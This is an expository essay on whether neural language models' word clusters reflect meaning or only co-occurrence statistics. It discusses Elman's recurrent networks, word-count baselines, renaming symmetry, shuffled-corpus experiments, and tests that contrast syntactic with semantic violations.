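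Averaging causes a further problem for the idea that the network is *only* sampling word pairs. Imagine a perfect predictor that uses the whole sentence so far. Let *h* be the words before the current word *k*. The predictor gives each next word *j* the probability *P*(*j* | *h*, *k*). Averaging these predictions over every occurrence of *k* gives

$$\sum_h P(h\mid k)\,P(j\mid h,k)=P(j\mid k)$$

The right-hand side is the simple next-word probability, *p*ₖ(*j*), so even a predictor with a perfect memory would match the table of word pairs after averaging. A match between averages is therefore weak evidence about what a network can do, although the equation applies to outputs, and hidden vectors need not average in quite the same way.

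A table of word pairs has only one row for "eat", so it must make the same prediction after "woman eat" and "dragon eat", although the templates allow more kinds of object after "dragon eat". Scoring the table against the same likelihoods as the network would show how much of the network's accuracy required memory of words before the current one.

Even if the network's clusters match those from word statistics, and a person with a counting program could obtain the information more easily, the network's learning is not trivial. Finch and Chater told their program which positions to count and how to compare the results. Elman's network was trained only to predict the next word, yet its hidden layer came to carry similar information.

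Matching plain word counts does not show that the clusters lack semantic content. What counting finds depends on the text, and the newsgroup counts grouped countries with countries, which most people would call a semantic grouping. The match supports the profile hypothesis, but it cannot settle whether a word's profile is part of its meaning.

### The choice of context

So far "plain word statistics" has sounded like a single thing, but a researcher has to decide what counts as a word's context. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, varied that decision while keeping the learning method the same. They used skip-gram, a method from the word2vec software that gives a vector **v** to each word *w* and each context *c*. Training makes the following probability high for pairs that occur in the text and low for randomly made pairs:

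$$P(\text{real}\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}}$$

They trained three sets of vectors on English Wikipedia. The first used the five words on either side of a word as its context, and the second used the two words on either side. For the third, a parser identified the grammatical relations in each sentence, and a word's context was the words related to it, each labeled with the type of relation.

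Their example is "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". A two-word window around "discovers" includes "Australian", which has no direct grammatical link to the verb, and misses "telescope". The parsed contexts leave out "Australian" and include "telescope". They also mark "scientist" as the subject and "star" as the object, whereas the plain window treats both only as neighbors.

These are the first three words in each list of nearest neighbors by cosine:

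| Word | Five words either side | Two words either side | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts |
| Florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville | fla, alabama, gainesville | texas, louisiana, georgia |
| Turing | nondeterministic, non-deterministic, computability | non-deterministic, finite-state, nondeterministic | pauling, hotelling, heting |

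Wide windows put Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, near other words from the books. Grammatical relations put it near other schools. Florida's nearest neighbors changed from its own cities to other states. Levy and Goldberg call the first kind of similarity topical, where words belong to the same subject, and the second functional, where words behave alike. Some words changed less, such as "Batman", whose neighbors were mostly other superheroes in all three cases.

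They then tested the contrast on a standard list of word pairs that people had sorted into similar and merely related. The vectors based on grammatical relations did best at ranking similar pairs above related ones, followed by those based on the two-word window and then the five-word window. The order reversed when the aim was to rank related pairs first.

If a network groups "dog" with "cat" and a baseline built from a five-word window groups it with "leash", the network may only be tracking a narrower kind of context. Researchers should try several profiles before concluding that the network has learned more than a profile captures.

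Trying many statistics also carries a risk. Thornton lists many possible variations, including longer runs of words, runs with gaps, and counts over text in which class labels have replaced the words. If a network was trained only on text, a researcher who tries enough statistics will probably find one that matches its clusters. The match means more if the researcher chooses a simple statistic in advance. Counts over parsed text are less simple than they look, because the parser adds knowledge of grammar that the raw text does not label.

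### The same check on present-day models

Recent studies use the counts to derive mathematically what shape the vectors should take. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) examines "is-a" hierarchies, in which a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, using examples from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Its main assumption, which Nava and Wyart checked in text, is that words closer together in the hierarchy occur near each other more often.

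They compared *P*ᵢⱼ, the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, with *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ, the value expected if the words were independent:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

On average, this quantity falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart's fitted curve gives about 0.57 for "bird" and "animal" (one step), 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps) and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower" (four steps).

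They proved that, in an idealized hierarchy with this kind of decline, the main directions of variation among the word vectors split the tree from coarse to fine. Apart from a direction that reflects only depth in the tree, the largest separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors that this Google language model uses to score each possible next word. Nava and Wyart conclude that the model need not have a special mechanism for hierarchies.

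This repeats Elman's tree of animates and inanimates on real text, with a derivation instead of a visual comparison. "Need not" is the right wording for the conclusion, because co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but Gemma may have learned other things about birds that the geometry doesn't reveal. The unembeddings are also fixed vectors, one per token, so like Elman's averages, they cannot show how the model treats a word in a particular sentence.

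Co-occurrence here includes more than how often the words in a cluster appear with each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) examined the months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and the researchers proved that this pattern produces a circle in word vectors. They then removed every sentence containing two months and recalculated the vectors. The circle remained when the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions.

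They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year. For example, "snow" and "skiing" can place December and January close together even if no sentence mentions both months. Deleting direct links between two words is therefore a poor test of whether a network has gone beyond word statistics, because links through the rest of the vocabulary can preserve the same arrangement.

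### When baselines pass a test for syntax

Plain statistics can also check claims about what a network does with whole sentences. In 2019, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen applied a method from psychology called syntactic priming to LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to keep information over many words. People who have just read a certain kind of sentence find another of the same kind less surprising. The researchers briefly trained each network on sentences of one type, then measured how far surprisal, which is higher for less probable words, fell on new sentences. A larger fall for the same type than for other types would suggest that the network represented their shared structure.

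The seven types included two kinds of relative clause that look much alike. In "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", the cake is the object of "baked", while in "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers", the baker is the subject of "baked". The LSTMs adapted more to sentences of the same type, and the researchers took this as evidence of abstract syntactic knowledge.

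Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, ran the test on two baselines. The first was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, here up to four words long. It has no representation of clauses, subjects or objects. For the second, they adapted the same trained LSTMs on sentences with their words in random order, then tested them on normal sentences. Any benefit from the adaptation had to come from which words appeared, since their order carried no information.

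Each baseline passed on six of the seven sentence types. The n-gram model failed on one kind of passive relative clause, the same type on which the scrambled sentences had their largest relative effect. Across the broader groups, the n-gram model showed the expected pattern for coordinated sentences but not for relative clauses, and the scrambled version did the reverse.

Both baselines had smaller effects than the original LSTMs, though the scrambled version's effect was about ten times the n-gram model's. The original networks may therefore have used syntax as well. Kodner and Gupta think word order and word choice together explain the LSTMs' larger effect, which is plausible given how the two baselines complement each other, but they did not build a model that combines the two without syntax. Their firmer point is that the baselines also passed the test, which required only that surprise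 fall more for the same type and did not specify how much more would require syntax.

The LSTMs had already learned from normal text, so the scrambled baseline is not entirely free of syntax. But it shows that the adaptation sentences did not need any structure to produce the effect. One likely reason is that the original researchers had allowed only sentences that made sense. Verbs that fit naturally in one type of clause may also appear with similar words elsewhere, so associations between words can look like knowledge of syntax. The concern with Elman's tree was the reverse, that grammatical position might look like knowledge of meaning.

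Other tests have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) examined BLiMP, a large collection of sentence pairs that test grammar. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the noun and verb are adjacent, so counts of word pairs could be enough to pass them. But an n-gram baseline performed largely at chance on the sentences that Marvin and Linzen (2018) built for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, so a network that succeeds on those sentences must be using more than short runs of words.

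It may still be using something simpler than grammar. The other two agreement sets in BLiMP place a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, so counting adjacent word pairs is not enough to pass them. But the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a program could pass by matching the verb to the first noun, without identifying the subject.

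## Replacing the words with nonsense tokens

The comparisons with word counts kept the training text and swapped the network for something simpler. A researcher can also keep the network and change the text. The colleague from the opening dispute had such a change in mind, in which "dog" becomes "blick" and "cat" becomes "dax". Written out in full, the colleague's argument runs as follows:

1. A network like Elman's receives each word as an arbitrary code, so it gets no information from the word's spelling or from the thing the word refers to.
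2. Nonsense tokens such as "blick" have no meaning.
3. A new network will form the same clusters if we train it on nonsense tokens arranged in the same way as the original words.
4. The clusters therefore do not depend on meaning.
5. The only thing the nonsense corpus shares with the original is its grammar.
6. The clusters therefore reflect grammar alone.

The phrase "arranged in the same way" is the weak point because it fits two quite different corpora. Consistent renaming replaces each word with its own nonsense token throughout, so "blick" appears exactly where "dog" did. Within-category shuffling preserves only the grammatical pattern, so any noun can appear where "dog" did.

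The argument works only if steps 3 and 5 hold for the same corpus. A renamed corpus gives the same clusters, but it shares much more than grammar with the original. If the original clusters depended on which nouns go with which verbs, there is no reason to expect the same clusters from a shuffled corpus, which shares little except grammar with the original.

### Why renaming cannot change the tree

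Elman's network received each word as a list of 31 numbers with a single 1 in it, not as letters. The English words beside those lists in the 1990 paper are translations for the reader. If "blick" replaces "dog" but keeps its code, the input file doesn't change, so training from the same starting weights produces the same activation vectors. Only the labels that a person writes on the tree change. In this sense, Elman had already trained a network on nonsense tokens. He reports in a footnote that Jay McClelland compared the task to "trying to learn a language by listening to the radio".

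Renaming takes more work to analyze if the codes change too, so that "blick" has its 1 in a different position from "dog". A permutation matrix *P*, a table of 0s and 1s with a single 1 in each row and column, describes such a reassignment. The new code for each word is **x**′ = *P***x**, and the targets move in the same way. Now take the starting weights of the original network and give a second network the same weights, with rows and columns moved to match the new codes:

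$$W'=WP^{\mathsf T},\qquad V'=PV,\qquad \mathbf{c}'=P\mathbf{c}$$

The weights *U* and the constants **b** stay as they were, since they have nothing to do with the codes. Multiplying by *P* and then by its transpose moves every position away and back again, so

$$W'\mathbf{x}'_t=WP^{\mathsf T}P\,\mathbf{x}_t=W\mathbf{x}_t$$

The two hidden layers therefore hold identical numbers. The outputs and targets contain the same numbers in new positions, so the errors match.

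Training preserves this match. Back-propagation changes *W* by a step size η, times the error signal **δ** at the hidden units, times the current input. For the two networks, the changes are

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_t\mathbf{x}_t^{\mathsf T},\qquad \Delta W'=-\eta\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_t(P\mathbf{x}_t)^{\mathsf T}=\Delta W\,P^{\mathsf T}$$

After the update, *W*′ is still *W* with its columns moved. The same reasoning applies to *V* and **c**, so the hidden layers have the same values at every word through all six passes of training. A clustering program must therefore produce the same tree.

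In practice, the second network would draw its own starting weights at random instead of copying them from the first. But a program usually draws each weight in *W* independently from one distribution, so a table of weights is exactly as likely as the same table with its columns reordered. The same goes for *V* and **c**. Over many runs, every possible tree will therefore appear as often for the renamed corpus as for the original. Two runs may still give different trees, as Elman's and Chater and Conkey's did on the same grammar, so a single mismatch after renaming would prove nothing.

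The general form of this result is well known in learning theory. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, call a training procedure equivariant under a transformation *g* if

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})\overset{d}{=}\mathcal{A}(g(\mathcal{D}))\circ g$$

Here 𝒜(𝒟) is the function that the procedure learns from data 𝒟, and the equals sign with a *d* over it means "has the same probability distribution as". Training on transformed inputs and transforming the test inputs too gives the same results as using the original inputs for both, apart from random variation. This holds for reordering the inputs if the first layer's weights are independent draws from one distribution and the input reaches the rest of the network only through that layer. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider networks with a single output number, so the word-prediction case also needs the step for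 *V* and **c** above. They use the symmetry to prove limits on learning. If a procedure can learn one problem, it can learn every reordering of that problem equally well, and for some problems the whole family of reorderings is too varied to learn efficiently.

The derivation assumes that the codes carry no information of their own. Another simulation in Elman's paper breaks this assumption. It used a stream of made-up syllables, and the codes for the six letters recorded features of their sounds, so "b", "d" and "g" all had the same value for "consonant". The consonants came in random order, so the network could not predict which one was next, but its error on the consonant feature was low because it had learned when a consonant was due. Arbitrary codes for the letters would remove the built-in similarity, and the hidden layer might well look different.

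Starting weights can also carry information. The symmetry doesn't hold for a network that has already learned English, so giving pseudowords to a trained model is a different experiment.

### One network, two copies of English

Researchers who study multilingual models have carried out consistent renaming on real text. They wanted to know why BERT, a Google language model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, represents translations alike when it trains on many languages without a dictionary. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) describes "Fake-English", made by adding a large constant to the number that stands for each character in English Wikipedia. The result shares no characters with English and is otherwise the same language. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) calls such a copy a cloned language. If π takes each token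 to its copy, the clone gives every sentence the probability of the original:

$$p'\big(\pi(w_1),\ldots,\pi(w_n)\big)=p(w_1,\ldots,w_n)$$

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained a small version of BERT on an easy-to-read New Testament and a Fake-English copy of it together. They made the copy by splitting the text into tokens and then adding 2,048 to each token's number. Shifting the characters instead could have changed where the tokenizer split words such as "dry-cleaning", so the two versions might not have matched token for token.

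They then fed the model each token alone and checked whether its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity in the other version was its own copy. This was true for 88 percent of tokens at the input layer and 79 percent at the eighth layer. When they averaged the eighth-layer vectors over whole sentences, the nearest neighbor was the matching sentence 97 percent of the time. An untrained model scored about zero on these tests.

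The model had no dictionary linking "dog" to its renamed copy, but the two versions shared some features, including the codes for positions in a sentence. When Dufter and Schütze gave each version its own position codes, the average score over the word and sentence tests fell from 0.70 to 0.30. When they reversed the word order of Fake-English, the score fell to 0.01, although the model predicted hidden words almost as well as before. So the match between copies came largely from token order.

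This goes further than the derivation, which covers two networks that each read one version. In that case, the distances within one version must match those within the other, but nothing determines where the two versions would lie relative to each other in a shared space. The alignment Dufter and Schütze found is also fragile. The average score was only 0.25 when each version got a different half of the text, which left no parallel sentences.

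*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) likewise used two copies of English with separate tokens. This separation alone was enough to keep most of what the model learned in one copy from carrying over to the other. Two words can therefore have perfectly matching profiles without the network treating them as names for the same thing.

### A corpus small enough to check by hand

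Renaming keeps every link between words. A tiny corpus, A, can illustrate what shuffling removes. The subject of each sentence is "dog" or "cat", and the verb is "eats" or "chases". The object is "bread" or "cake" after "eats", and "dog" or "cat" after "chases". The eight possible sentences, from "dog eats bread" to "cat chases cat", are equally likely.

Across the eight sentences, "dog" occurs six times. Twice the next word is "eats", twice it is "chases", and twice the sentence ends. Its next-word profile is therefore ⅓, ⅓, ⅓. "Cat" has the same profile, so the two are at distance 0. "Bread" always ends its sentence, which gives it a profile of 0, 0, 1. The distance between "dog" and "bread" is

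$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac23\right)^2}\approx0.82$$

In corpus B, any of the four nouns can fill either noun slot, which gives 32 equally likely sentences, including "bread chases cake" and "cake eats dog". Each noun is now a subject half the time and an object half the time, so the next word is "eats" with probability ¼ and "chases" with probability ¼, and the sentence ends with probability ½. Because these probabilities are the same for all four nouns, the distance between any two of them is 0.

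| Pair | Corpus A | Corpus A, renamed | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog, bread | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| eats, chases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| dog, eats | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Average linkage gives corpus A a tree with one branch for verbs and one for nouns, which splits into animals and foods. The renamed corpus gives the same tree, with "blick" and "dax" in place of "dog" and "cat". In corpus B, the nouns and verbs are still far apart, but the noun branch has no divisions. Profiles of preceding words show the same pattern, with "dog" and "bread" 1.25 apart in corpus A and 0 apart in corpus B.

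These are distances between profiles, and the distances between a network's hidden vectors need not match them. But the symmetry that keeps the tree unchanged under renaming also limits what a network can learn from corpus B. Swapping "dog" and "bread" throughout corpus B gives corpus B again, with the same 32 sentences equally likely. A network trained on it is therefore as likely to place "cat" nearer to "bread" as nearer to "dog", so it may group the animals in a given run but won't tend to do so over many runs.

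The clustering program will still draw a tree for the nouns. In a sample where each noun occurs 1,000 times, two nouns' next-word profiles would be roughly 0.04 apart by chance alone. Training several networks on separately shuffled corpora would show which groups are accidental, since those groups should differ from network to network.

Shuffling a real corpus also differs from writing corpus B because shuffling normally keeps each word's frequency. If we randomly shuffle the nouns of corpus A among their positions, "dog" and "cat" will each still be three times as common as "bread" and "cake". Their profiles will be the same, but the network will train on more examples of the animals, and its vectors might separate common nouns from rare ones. On this corpus, that would look exactly like a split between animals and foods. A researcher could avoid the problem by comparing only nouns of similar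 frequency.

### What the two procedures prove

Renaming the words proves that the clusters do not depend directly on meaning outside the corpus. A fact about dogs can affect the tree only by affecting which words occur in which order. No experiment is needed to establish this for a network of any size that meets the conditions of the derivation.

But renaming does not prove that the clusters reflect grammar alone. Corpus A has no sentence in which somebody chases bread, because its rules follow what dogs, cats and bread are like. In ordinary text, as Harris observed, meaning helps determine which words people put together. Renaming preserves all the resulting patterns. The renamed text looks like nonsense to a reader without the list of replacements, but anyone with the list could recover the original.

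Someone who believes that the network has learned meanings can also accept the whole derivation. A French child learns "chien" where an English child learns "dog", and nobody concludes that the children don't know what their words mean. Names are arbitrary, so knowledge of meaning should survive a change of names. A network that had worked out everything about dogs from text would pass the renaming test, but so would one that had learned only word order. The dispute therefore depends on other questions, such as whether one could reinterpret the same inputs as being about something else.

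Within-category shuffling is the better experiment because it can give more than one result. If the division between animals and foods disappears, it depended on links between particular words, and the slot hypothesis is wrong about that division. If the division survives in nouns of matched frequency, either grammatical slots were enough to produce it or the shuffle failed to remove some of the links. Neither result would separate the profile hypothesis from the meaning hypothesis, because anything a network can learn about the meanings of nouns from corpus A must come from the links that shuffling destroys.

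The result also depends on how the researcher draws the categories, so a claim that a cluster "survives shuffling" means little without a list of them. If the categories are "animal noun" and "food noun", shuffling corpus A changes nothing, and the split survives. But if all the verbs in Elman's corpus are in one category, shuffling puts "sleep" in front of objects and leaves "smash" without one. This erases the distinction between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't, which most linguists would call grammatical.

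### The word "zog"

Elman also replaced a single word, "man", with an invented one, "zog", after the network had finished learning. He froze the weights and gave "zog" a code that the network had never received. He then created 10,000 new sentences with "zog" wherever "man" could occur, ran them through the network once and clustered the averaged vectors as before. In the new tree, "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as "man" had in the old one.

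The derivation for renaming does not explain this, because it assumes a network that trains on the renamed text from the start. Here no weight changed after "zog" appeared. The explanation lies in the update rule. Compare an occurrence of "zog" with an occurrence of "man" after the same earlier words. The hidden units' totals, before they pass through σ, are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{zog}}+U\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf{w}_{\text{man}}+U\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}$$

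The two totals differ by **w**\_zog − **w**\_man in every context, because the earlier words contribute the same amount to both. "Zog" presumably used one of the two spare input positions, which had held a 0 throughout training. Back-propagation changes a column of *W* in proportion to its input, so the column for "zog" would still have had its random starting values. The position of "zog" beside the human nouns must then have come from the copied state, which depends on the words before it.

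Elman interprets the result to mean that in certain contexts the network "expects *man*, or something very much like it". But Kolen's account of untrained networks suggests an explanation that doesn't require training. Kolen compares a hidden state to an address whose first entry is the latest input, whose second entry is the input before that, and so on. The addresses for "zog" and "man" differ only in the first entry. Averaged over many sentences, the shared entries should bring the two words' hidden states closer together even in a network with random weights. Kolen does not discuss "zog", and Elman did not run it through an untrained network, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

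The averaging matters here too, because it combines clues from different sentences. At the start of a sentence, "zog" could be a person, an animal, a monster or a rock, but later in a sentence the preceding words narrow the options. The network could not store these clues from one sentence to the next because its weights were frozen. A person who meets a new word repeatedly combines the clues without help, and Elman suggests that real learners could use word order to make intelligent guesses about what new words mean.

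A harder test would look at the network's predictions after "zog". If "zog" worked like "man" inside the network, those predictions should include "eat", "sleep" and the other verbs that follow "man", in about the right proportions. Elman reports only where "zog" fell in the tree.

### Training on text shuffled by grammatical tag

Software that labels each word with its part of speech has made it easy to swap out the words in real text. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) does this with image captions, turning a sentence about a black dog running beneath a blue sky into "A silver table jumps under a green sea". Its program keeps the function words and replaces each content word with another that has the same label, choosing common words more often than rare ones. The paper uses these captions as controls and trains no model on them.

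*Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) also uses the method, to train a system that takes two sentences and writes a third with the meaning of one and the syntax of the other. The program randomly replaced words in the sentence that supplied the syntax with others that had the same tag. The aim was to force the syntax encoder to form a more abstract representation, since the particular words were no longer a reliable guide.

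Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, come closest to the experiment that the dispute calls for. They trained models on a shuffled version of C4, a large collection of web text. To make it, they pooled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by grammatical tag and replaced each word with a different one from the same pool. The tags distinguish singular nouns from plural ones and past-tense verbs from other forms. Function words and punctuation stayed where they were. They call the result "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's poem, but it consists of ordinary English words rather than pseudowords.

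Mita and colleagues trained separate models with about a billion weights on the natural and the shuffled text, and tested each on new text of its own kind. They measured the difference in loss, the average surprisal per token:

$$\Delta_{\text{sens}}=L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{natural}}$$

Even a perfect predictor would show some of this difference. Identifying one of corpus A's 8 equally likely sentences takes 3 bits, while identifying one of corpus B's 32 takes 5. A perfect predictor would therefore do worse on corpus B by 2 bits per sentence, because the verb no longer helps predict the nouns. The difference for a single model reflects both this property of the text and what the model has learned, so comparisons between models are more useful.

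Mita and colleagues compared models that started from random weights with models first trained for 500 steps on artificial strings. One type of string consisted of many kinds of brackets that could cross one another. Another type, which they designed, contained no words but encoded phrase structure, agreement and movement according to a theory of syntax. They report that the models without this initial training relied heavily on co-occurrence, and that the syntax-based strings led to a smaller difference in loss than the crossing brackets did. They suggest that explicit markers of structure in the syntax-based strings made it easier for the models to rely on structure later.

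A small difference could also mean that a model did badly on natural text. That is unlikely here, because both kinds of preparation helped the models learn natural text faster, by about the same amount. Still, loss is a single number, so it can show that a model lost useful information when the links between words disappeared, but not which distinctions its hidden layers kept.

The shuffled text may also contain less grammar than Mita and colleagues intended. They say that matching the tags guarantees well-formed sentences, but "put" and "slept" can both carry the past-tense tag, and "she slept the keys on the table" is not well formed. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses a stricter method, replacing a word only with others that occur in the same syntactic context. In tests on five languages, this method found replacements for most content words. Verbs were the hardest to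 replace, partly because many have complex requirements that few other verbs share. Shuffling by tag ignores those requirements, so a division among verbs that disappeared after shuffling could have been either grammatical or semantic.

Some links between content words may also survive. Mita and colleagues describe a document-level shuffle, with pools of words from each processing batch. If a pool covers only one document or a few on related subjects, a shuffled recipe will still be full of cooking words, though in the wrong places. "Flour" and "oven" would still occur near each other, and a network with a long enough memory could group them by topic. Pooling words across the whole corpus would prevent this.

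No published study seems to have clustered the hidden states of a network trained on text shuffled in this way, so the prediction that selectional clusters should vanish and grammatical ones remain rests only on the reasoning about profiles and symmetry. An easy first test would be to shuffle all the nouns in Elman's 29-word corpus together, shuffle verbs only with others that have the same need for an object, and train a few dozen networks on the results. Foods and breakable things should no longer form separate branches, but the verbs should divide as before. The same shuffle on the speech to children that Huebner and Willits used would tell us more, because nobody wrote selectional restrictions into that corpus by hand.

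## Separating grammatical from semantic distinctions within one network

Shuffling removes the links between particular words before training starts. A researcher can also leave the training text intact and test the trained network on two kinds of bad sentence: those that break a rule of grammar, and those that are grammatical but pair a verb with an unsuitable noun. If the two kinds put the hidden layer into consistently different states, the same hidden units can represent both distinctions, and an observer can tell them apart.

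### Scoring a sentence by its least likely words

Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, came close to this test while studying something else. Elman had found that a simple recurrent network could learn sentences with embedded clauses only if it began with simple sentences or a limited memory. Rohde and Plaut found that neither restriction was necessary, and that such restrictions hindered learning as they made the artificial language more like English by adding semantic constraints to the syntactic ones.

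They also scored each sentence using a measure that Tabor and Hutchins describe, the logarithm of the product of the two lowest probabilities the network gave to words in the sentence. On average, normal sentences scored highest, followed by sentences that broke selectional restrictions and then ungrammatical sentences.

This ranking is compatible with a single scale of improbability, on which semantic oddity is a milder case of bad grammar. Marcus (1999) objected that Rohde and Plaut's network made no principled distinction between infrequent and ungrammatical sentences, and that it provided no semantic representation of the sentences. His reply reused their title, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*.

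### Distance from familiar states

To explain the ranking, Tabor and Hutchins examined the hidden states as well as the predictions. Their grammar, which resembled Elman's, had 19 equally likely sentence patterns and one to four words in each word class. Unlike Elman's stream, theirs had a period after every sentence, so a network could learn that a sentence should not end straight after "destroy".

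They used a simple recurrent network with three hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. Only the middle layer received a copy of its own previous state. They trained the network on about a million words, until its predictions were close enough to the grammar's exact probabilities to show that it distinguished all the contexts.

Some test sentences broke selectional restrictions, for example by having an inanimate thing eat food. Others broke subcategorization rules by giving a verb an object it never takes or leaving out an object it requires.

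For each sentence, they found the word *t*\* to which the network had given the lowest probability. They then measured how far the hidden state at that word was from the nearest state in *V*, a set of states recorded while the network read 2,000 words of normal sentences:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\,p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1}),\qquad D=\min_{\mathbf{v}\in V}\lVert\mathbf{h}_{t^*}-\mathbf{v}\rVert$$

They repeated the simulation with a verb-final grammar, which had the same patterns but put the verb after its object. Linguistic theory treats word order as independent of the contrast between the two kinds of violation, so the contrast should survive the change. The table gives the average log probability of the least likely word and the average distance *D*:

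| Sentences | Log probability, verb in the middle | Log probability, verb-final | Distance, verb in the middle | Distance, verb-final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | −1.56 | −1.60 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Selectional violations | −4.18 | −5.37 | 0.176 | 0.288 |
| Subcategorization violations | −5.21 | −6.81 | 0.360 | 0.625 |

In both word orders, subcategorization violations produced states about twice as far from familiar ones as selectional violations did. All differences within each language were statistically significant.

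However, the distances for the two kinds of violation overlap a lot. With the verb in the middle, the standard deviation was 0.206 for selectional violations and 0.266 for subcategorization violations. If the distances followed bell curves with these averages and spreads, a random subcategorization violation would lie farther out than a random selectional violation only about 71 percent of the time. The same calculation gives about 74 percent for the verb-final language. The real distances can't follow bell curves exactly, since none can fall below zero, but they overlap too much for anyone to reliably identify the kind of violation in a single sentence from its distance.

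### Broad classes and narrow classes

Tabor and Hutchins attribute the difference to the size of the classes. Subcategorization depends on broad classes, such as all verbs that need an object, so a large share of the training sentences helps the network learn it. Selectional restrictions depend on narrower classes, such as verbs of eating, and fewer sentences help the network learn each one. Training therefore moves the broad classes far apart in the hidden layer and the narrow ones only slightly apart.

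A violation occurs when the current word conflicts with the words before it. Tabor and Hutchins say the network averages the conflicting signals. Suppose the earlier words normally lead to states around a point **a**, and the current word normally belongs with states around **b**. An even average lies halfway between them, at a distance from either point of

$$\left\lVert\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{2}-\mathbf{a}\right\rVert=\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert$$

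In this simplified picture, the average distances of 0.176 and 0.360 would correspond to gaps of about 0.35 between narrow clusters and 0.72 between broad ones. Tabor and Hutchins do not report these gaps, though they would be easy to measure, so the explanation is plausible but only partly tested.

Rohde (2004), in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*, gives a similar account of how learning arranges words. Training gradually clusters words with similar statistics, and subtler patterns can later separate them again, possibly along directions at right angles to the earlier ones. If so, the two kinds of violation might differ in direction as well as in distance. The distance *D* does not measure direction, so it may understate how well an observer could separate them.

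The account also helps explain the difference between "Dogs moo" and "Dogs barks". Every sentence with a plural subject and a present-tense verb is evidence about agreement, while only sentences about dogs or mooing are evidence about whether dogs moo. "Dogs barks" breaks the broader pattern, so it should produce a more unusual hidden state than "Dogs moo" does.

But a syntactic rule need not cover more words than a semantic one. Few English verbs have the same requirements as "put", while many need an animate subject. If the number of words a rule covers determines distance, "Ermin put the book" could produce a smaller distance in a network trained on English than "The rock admired the book", even though linguists would call the first error syntactic and the second semantic. A grammar with narrow syntactic classes and broad semantic ones would show whether Tabor and Hutchins's measure tracks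 grammar or just the number of words a rule covers, but they did not build one.

### A network that takes time to settle

Distances give little information about how a network would process a sentence over time, and experiments with people suggest that syntactic and semantic violations differ in more than degree. In one experiment that Tabor and Hutchins cite, people began to detect syntactic errors about 100 milliseconds sooner than semantic ones. In eye-tracking studies, readers looked back abruptly at or soon after a syntactic error, but for semantic errors they did so mostly toward the end of the sentence.

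Tabor and Hutchins therefore designed a second model, the Bramble network. After each new word, its hidden units keep changing until they reach a stable state. The value *v*ᵢ of each unit follows the equation

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\tanh(v_j)-v_i$$

The unit stops changing when the right-hand side reaches zero. Training moves the stable states toward the centers of the clusters that ordinary sentences produce. Tabor and Hutchins counted the steps until the movement per step fell below a small threshold, with a limit of 200, and treated the count as a model of reading difficulty:

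| Sentences | Average steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Well-formed, generated by the grammar | 71.43 |
| Well-formed, drawn from a list of all such sentences | 83.69 |
| Selectional violations | 84.52 |
| Subcategorization violations | 122.85 |
| Other syntactic violations | 155.13 |

The two well-formed groups differ in how often they include rare sentences. Each pattern is equally likely, so a sentence is rarer when its pattern can produce more sentences. A pattern with three word classes of one word each would produce a single sentence, with a probability of 1 in 19. With four words in each class, it would produce 64 sentences, each with a probability of 1 in 1,216. Sampling from the list gives every sentence the same chance, so the rare ones appear much more often.

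Only the difference between 83.69 and 84.52 was not significant, so the Bramble network's settling times did not distinguish sentences that break a selectional restriction from legitimate but often uncommon ones. This supports Marcus's objection about semantic oddity, since people make this distinction easily. "The zebra sneezed on the accordion" is very rare, but it makes sense in a way that "The accordion sneezed on the zebra" does not. The objection is weaker for grammar, because even the sample from the full list settled much faster than the subcategorization violations.

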